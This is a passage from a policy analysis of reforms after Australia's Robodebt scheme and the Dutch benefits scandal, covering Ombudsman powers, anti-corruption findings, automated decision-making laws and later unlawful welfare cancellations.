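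The Dutch proposal for a bigger budget is more concrete, but more money would not solve the same problem in Australia, where the regulator already had extra funding and spent it on those assessments.

The inquiries also overlooked audit offices, although Dutch auditors had added to the pressure on the tax office to recover money. Holmes recommended that departments document the assumptions behind the savings they expect from compliance measures, so that the finance department can test them (15.5 and 15.6). The main recommendations from Holmes and the 2024 Dutch inquiry did not include having auditors look for money the government had wrongly taken as well as money it had wrongly paid.

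In *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, Mulgan (2024) places major responsibility for the scheme's illegality inside the departments. He blames the heads of legal divisions for not passing on their staff's doubts, and senior managers for not seeking independent expert advice. Without that advice, ministers could keep maintaining that the scheme was lawful. If Mulgan is right, the recommendations on legal advice matter more than any new power for the Ombudsman.

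His diagnosis fits Robodebt well, since DSS's lawyers had found the defect before the scheme began. It fits the Dutch case less well because, although Sandra Palmen's managers ignored her advice on the parents of one childminding agency, the highest court agreed with the tax office on the all-or-nothing rule.

### Would more watchdogs help?

Courts can't act until somebody sues. AUSPUBLAW's *Beyond ‘quiet criticism’* (2023) argues that an ombudsman is well placed to act sooner, because an ombudsman can investigate without a complaint. This supports making better use of an existing oversight body over creating another. But the Ombudsman used this power to investigate Robodebt in 2017, and his report helped DHS continue the scheme.

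InnovationAus is sceptical of both routes. It argues that the privacy regulator and the Ombudsman "have proven timid". New powers do little if officials are reluctant to use the ones they already have. InnovationAus also sees little reason to trust that Services Australia and the tax office will have improved enough.

More oversight can also do harm. Bouwmeester cites research finding that too much scrutiny can overburden an administration and make officials defensive, and that too many bodies with a veto can make policy disasters more likely. Another danger is that officials may mistake an oversight body's silence for approval. In Robodebt, the Ombudsman relied on an assurance from the head of DSS, and DHS then relied on the Ombudsman. An auditor of automated decisions could create the same problem.

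There is still a reasonable case for such an auditor, because no watchdog in either country had the routine job of checking a system's rules against the law and a sample of real cases before officials used it on thousands of people. An auditor would add to the existing oversight by doing this work independently and publishing the results.

It would also help if more people could afford to sue. Victoria Legal Aid's two cases forced the Australian government to get the legal opinion that ended the use of averaging as the sole basis for debts. Legal aid and community legal centres had done what the official watchdogs could not, yet Holmes made only a weak recommendation about them, that the government "have regard" to their public importance when it next reviewed their funding (12.4).

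## What had been put in place by December 2026

More than three years after Holmes reported, Australia has new laws on the Ombudsman and the tribunal, but none on automated decisions in general or on the age of the debts it pursues. In the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), the government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, some only in principle. It rejected Holmes's closing suggestion to repeal the section of the freedom of information law that keeps cabinet documents confidential. Some recommendations, including both on automated decisions, asked the government only to "consider" something, so accepting them committed it to little.

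| Reform | Recommendation | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to assist the Ombudsman, and access to records | 21.1, 21.2 | In force since 15 February 2025 |
| Publication of important tribunal decisions | 20.4 | In force since October 2024 |
| Revival of the Administrative Review Council | 20.5 | In force since October 2024 |
| Legal advice attached to budget proposals | 15.1 to 15.4 | Reported as in place, but the papers are confidential |
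| General law on automated decisions | 17.1 | Still in development |
| Body to audit automated decisions | 17.2 | None set up |
| Six-year limit on recovering debts | 18.2 | Not restored |
| Opening cabinet documents | Unnumbered | Refused |

### The Ombudsman's new powers

Australia's *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Act 2025* added section 32 to the Ombudsman Act. The section requires a department's head to ensure that the department uses its "best endeavours" to assist the Ombudsman, and puts the same duty on each member of staff. Holmes had wanted this duty for investigations. According to the Parliament of Australia, it also applies to preliminary inquiries and to checks on whether an agency has carried out earlier recommendations, so it would have covered the follow-up of 2017 to 2019 as well as Glenn's investigation.

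Investigators can now inspect and copy any relevant records, including electronic ones, when they visit a department. They can also search its computer systems remotely after giving written notice. A department can refuse remote access that would put its records or systems at unacceptable risk, but investigators can still visit in person. The Attorney-General can block access to particular records by issuing a certificate.

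Anyone who fails to give investigators reasonable help with a visit or a remote search commits an offence and can be fined up to 10 penalty units, which was $3,300 when the law took effect. The Act sets no penalty for breaking the duty in section 32, so an official who withholds a document when the Ombudsman merely asks for it breaks the law but doesn't risk this fine.

The power to search would have mattered more in 2017 than the duty. With access to DSS's email, Macleod's staff could have found the instructions for the 2014 advice and the messages in which officials decided what to leave out. But they would have had to use that power, and in 2017 they did not even issue the formal notices that the old law allowed. Iain Anderson, the Ombudsman, told the Senate committee that he did not expect to use remote access routinely. AAP reported that the government gave his office $2.3 million over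 four years for complaints and investigations. That might pay for a few extra staff.

Civil Liberties Australia called the changes "piecemeal" because the Ombudsman still could not rule on individual complaints. Matthew Groves, a law professor, replied that they were part of wider reforms that included the new tribunal and the revived council. He is right about those two, but the same response was also supposed to include a law on automated decisions.

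The Commonwealth Ombudsman could carry out some recommendations without parliament. In an internal plan from July 2023, *Robodebt Royal Commission Report* (2023), the office aimed to have investigators logging their communications with agencies by August. It also proposed that investigators should expect a department's lawyers to take part in own motion investigations, and should alert senior staff if they suspected a lawyer was neglecting their professional duties. Because these are internal policies, a later Ombudsman could drop them without much notice.

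### The NACC's list and the welfare groups' list

In February 2026 the NACC received advice that the government had implemented recommendations 15.1 to 15.5, on budget proposals, and 21.1 to 21.5, on the Ombudsman. The NACC (2026) published its findings a month later and made no recommendations of its own. It considered the existing measures "sufficient to prevent the corrupt conduct that occurred from happening again".

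It is hard for anyone outside the government to check whether departments follow the rules on legal advice. The rules apply to papers written for cabinet, which remain secret because the government refused to change the freedom of information law. If a department left unfavourable legal advice out of a proposal, the public might not find out until another royal commission.

In Open Forum's *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on*, the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which represents welfare organisations, welcomed the Ombudsman's stronger powers but said there was still no time limit on debt recovery. Services Australia also continued to collect debts while reviewing them unless the person asked for a pause. ACOSS wanted clearer protection for people in severe hardship and a legal duty to make sure people receive the right payment.

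The two lists are compatible, because the NACC looked at how officials deal with ministers and the Ombudsman, while ACOSS looked at how officials treat people who owe money. The government could do everything on the NACC's list and still ask someone to explain what they earned in a particular fortnight ten years ago.

The six-year limit would prevent that. Parliament abolished it in 2016, and the government accepted only in principle that it should return, promising to "carefully consider" the options. Andrew Wilkie's *Robodebt must never happen again* (2025) describes a bill on debt recovery and other unfinished recommendations that an independent MP introduced in August 2025. There is no sign that parliament has restored the limit since. Parliament can act quickly on Robodebt when the government wants it to. A bill about payments from the second class action settlement passed both houses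 in a week, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal on 14 October 2024, under a law that also revived the Administrative Review Council. The new tribunal must publish decisions that contain significant conclusions of law or have significant implications for policy. But this requirement depends on somebody recognising that a case is significant, and a DHS lawyer had marked Carney's March 2017 ruling as raising no important principle.

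### Automated decisions

The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public on a legal framework for automated decision-making between November 2024 and January 2025. In August 2025 the department was still "considering" one, according to its *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026 the government assigned the Attorney-General to lead the framework's development, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

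Independent MP Kate Chaney has tried to speed this up. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), introduced on 7 September, would make agencies disclose where they automate decisions, let humans override high-risk ones, and give people a right to a fast review. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) lists no progress after that day. There is also no sign of the audit body.

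Parliament has continued to authorise automation one law at a time, the practice Holmes had called a stopgap. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reports that it passed a bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme in August 2026. The bill lets computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion or making a judgment. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objected that automated decisions would be harder to review. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note Automated decision making* (2026) says an agency should ask the Attorney-General's Department for advice before having a provision like this drafted. That may prevent some bad laws, but it gives no rights to the people whose cases the computer decides.

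Agencies disclose little about the automation they already use. In January 2026 the Information Commissioner's office published a check of 23 agencies legally authorised to automate decisions. Only four disclosed on their websites that they did so, and none had published a policy on automated decisions.

A new privacy rule should improve this slightly. From 10 December 2026, organisations must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of personal information their programs use and the kinds of decisions that result, according to Fiona Chan's *The 2026 Automated Decision-Making Rules Will Expose Governance Gaps*. The OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) sets out the regulator's questions about how to apply the rule. Under such a rule, DHS would have had to disclose that it used tax records to decide debts, but not that it divided a year's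 income by 26.

### What happened to the officials

The public service held its own inquiry into whether officials had broken its code of conduct. According to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes*, the Royal Commission had referred only current employees, because only they could still be sanctioned. Agency heads and the minister for the public service added others, bringing the total to 16. Some former department heads argued that the law did not clearly allow an inquiry into their conduct, so parliament amended the law in August 2024 and validated the reviews already under way.

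The following month the commission announced that 12 of the 16 had broken the code a total of 97 times. It named only the two former department heads, Kathryn Campbell and Renee Leon. Neither could be disciplined, since both had left the public service.

The NACC took much longer. It received the names of six people in July 2023 and announced in June 2024 that it would not investigate them, saying the Royal Commission had already fully explored the issues. Hundreds of people complained, and the NACC's Inspector, Gail Furness, found that its commissioner, Paul Brereton, had a conflict of interest involving one of the six. Brereton had left the decision to a deputy but stayed involved in the discussions, and Furness classed that involvement as officer misconduct.

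Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, then reconsidered the referrals and decided that an investigation was in the public interest. The investigation began in April 2025 under a different deputy commissioner, Kylie Kilgour, who heard the six people and 33 other witnesses in private. It ended in March 2026 with findings of serious corrupt conduct against Withnell and Wilson, but no prosecutions.

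Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that the NACC can make people answer questions even if the answers incriminate them, but a criminal court cannot use those answers against them. This helps establish what happened but makes it harder to punish anyone for it. In Robodebt's case, the public has a detailed account of how cabinet and the Ombudsman were misled.

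Critics thought this was not enough. Greens senator Penny Allman-Payne said "the architects of Robodebt are still sitting pretty", The Point reported. Withnell and Wilson had both retired, so they could not be dismissed, and according to Monash Lens they faced little consequence beyond damage to their reputations. Monash Lens also argued that ministers could escape responsibility for such schemes by saying that nobody had advised them of a problem.

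The decision not to prosecute is defensible, since a trial without the compelled evidence would probably have failed. The 21-month delay between the referrals and the start of the investigation, caused by the original refusal to investigate, is not defensible. The private hearings are harder to justify because publicity was the only sanction left. The Australia Institute, a think tank, wants the NACC to be able to hold public hearings whenever that is in the public interest.

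In *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*, Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek said the government would now move to table the Royal Commission report's sealed chapter, which contained the referrals.

### Dutch reforms

The Netherlands changed its benefits law sooner. In 2020 parliament added the hardship clause that the cabinet had refused in 2004, and allowed the tax office to reduce disproportionate demands. In February 2022 the Council of State's judges announced that they would look more closely at whether a decision harmed a citizen more than its purpose justified. But in 2023 they said they would still apply a plain rule in an act of parliament unless a case involved circumstances that lawmakers had not considered. If parliament explicitly wrote something like the all-or-nothing rule into law, the judges might well uphold it again. A broader revision of general administrative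 law, on which the government consulted in 2023, has moved more slowly.

The government opened a public register of its algorithms in December 2022. The next month the Data Protection Authority set up a department to coordinate the regulators that deal with algorithms and to report regularly on the risks. The department is the closest thing in either country to the auditor Holmes had suggested, but it does not check every system before an agency uses it. The register relies on agencies to enter their own algorithms.

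Compensation has been slow. In December 2020 the Dutch government promised €30,000 to each wronged parent, and close to 70,000 people had applied when registration closed at the end of 2023. Parents who had lost more needed a separate assessment, and many waited years for it.

### Jobseekers' payments cancelled by computer

The best test of the Australian reforms so far involves a different department, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR). DEWR and Services Australia penalise unemployed people who miss appointments or fail to apply for enough jobs, and repeat offenders can lose four weeks' benefit. An officer at Services Australia considers whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If not, the officer records the failure on a computer, which then cancels the payment.

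Until April 2022 this was lawful, because the Social Security (Administration) Act required the department to impose the penalty. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the Act, so officers had to decide whether cancellation was appropriate, for instance when someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon. But nobody changed the computer system, which went on cancelling payments as soon as an officer recorded a failure, and 964 people lost their benefit unlawfully.

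The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) traces the mistake to assumptions much like those of 2015. DEWR's policy officials thought its lawyers knew that the system was automated, while the lawyers thought the policy officials understood what the amendment meant. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and said a meeting to discuss it was "critically important". DEWR replied that it did not intend to change any processes, and Services Australia raised no further concerns, just as DSS had stopped objecting once DHS assured it that nothing would change.

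Both agencies' quality checks covered individual decisions and whether the software followed its own rules, but not whether the software complied with the law. Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else, two months after Holmes published her report.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2022 | The law changes and the computer system does not |
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers raise the problem |
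| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft legal advice |
| 4 July 2024 | DEWR pauses the cancellations without announcing it |
| September 2024 | The lawyers finalise their advice |
| 27 November 2024 | DEWR staff tell the Ombudsman's office |
| 4 February 2025 | The Ombudsman announces an investigation |
| August 2025 | The Ombudsman reports that the cancellations were unlawful |

DEWR stopped cancelling payments about ten months after the first warning, whereas stopping Robodebt took almost five years from the 2014 advice. DEWR also acted on draft legal advice, while DSS had left the Clayton Utz draft unused for over a year. But DEWR kept cancelling payments for more than three months after receiving the draft, and took about six months to have it finalised. Holmes had recommended that DSS and Services Australia finalise draft advice within three months. In May 2023 the Attorney-General's Department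 had told the heads of legal services across the government that they could not disregard advice just because it was a draft.

The Ombudsman was no quicker to catch this than his predecessor had been to catch Robodebt. His investigation began almost three years after the unlawful cancellations started and seven months after they stopped. ACOSS (2025) described the investigation as a response to ACOSS's complaint, which reached his office on 6 December 2024, two days after DEWR's secretary formally reported the problem.

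He was much clearer than Glenn, however, and said that the agencies had acted contrary to law. His task was easier because DEWR had disclosed legal advice against its own practice, whereas DSS and DHS were defending averaging. The new duty of assistance applied to his investigation, which he had announced eleven days before the duty took effect. Even so, DEWR gave him no evidence of how it had consulted other agencies about the amendment.

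Waiting for a general law on automated decisions made matters worse for jobseekers. The 2022 amendments had also required DEWR's secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding safeguards on matters such as bias and natural justice. DEWR had a draft in 2023 but set it aside to wait for the government-wide framework Holmes had recommended, so that the two would match, and jobseekers ended up with neither. The Ombudsman reasonably replied that DEWR could have issued its own rules and revised them later.

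### The second report and the restart

In December 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) examined how DEWR was compensating people. By then 604 of the 964 had received a total of $872,963.80. This averaged about $1,445 each, or roughly four weeks' benefit. The Ombudsman found the process unfair because anyone claiming further losses had to find old records to prove them, although the mistake was the department's. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with an average of 16% of people using the employment service.

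He also mentioned concerns about a separate penalty for people who do not get back in touch with their employment service within four weeks. He cited a Guardian analysis, according to which more than 300,000 people had lost payments illegally. DEWR had paused these cancellations in September 2024 and other penalties in March 2025. After a review, the consulting firm Deloitte reported in June 2025 that it could give no assurance about the system's decisions.

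DEWR promised in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* that reductions and cancellations would not resume until it could clearly demonstrate that the process complied with the law. On 26 October 2026 it restarted the four-week cancellations, along with suspensions for people who refuse work. DEWR's *Assuring integrity Targeted Compliance Framework* says that the remaining penalties, including the one under which the 964 people lost their benefit, should return in early 2027. Duggan's *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* says that these penalties will stay paused until a human takes part in key decisions.

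Advocates said the government had not shown how it had dealt with the unlawful decisions (Brookes, 2026, *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*). DEWR pointed to changes in its software, guidance and training. The department may well have fixed the faults, but its secretary, Simon Duggan, decides when a penalty is safe to resume, and no outside body has to agree. The Digital Protections Framework was still a draft when the penalties resumed, more than four years after parliament had asked for it.

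A case in aged care moved faster. In November 2025 the health department made it compulsory to use a computer tool to decide how much support older people receive, and human assessors could not override it. Within about five months, the Ombudsman's office confirmed that it was investigating complaints. The tool stayed in use, and by July 2026 the department had received 834 requests to review the tool's results. The Senate passed a bill to let assessors overrule the tool. The government then introduced a narrower exception, which according to Chaney covers only "clearly incorrect" results.

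### Dutch student grants

DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, checks whether students who claim the higher grant for living away from home actually live away from home. For about a decade, it used a risk profile based on age, type of education and distance from the parents' address to help choose whom to check. The profile led inspectors disproportionately to students with a migration background, although it did not use ethnicity.

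Journalists reported this in June 2023, and the education minister soon had DUO stop using the profile. PwC, which had earlier traced the Palmen memo, concluded in March 2024 that the checks had indirectly discriminated, and the government apologised. The Data Protection Authority confirmed in November 2024 that the profile was discriminatory and unlawful. That month the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

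DUO stopped much faster than the tax office had, and the government repaid students without making each of them go to court. But DUO kept using its own profile for nearly three years after the Authority declared the tax office's use of nationality discriminatory in July 2020. The Authority had been coordinating algorithm oversight for about five months when the journalists published their findings.
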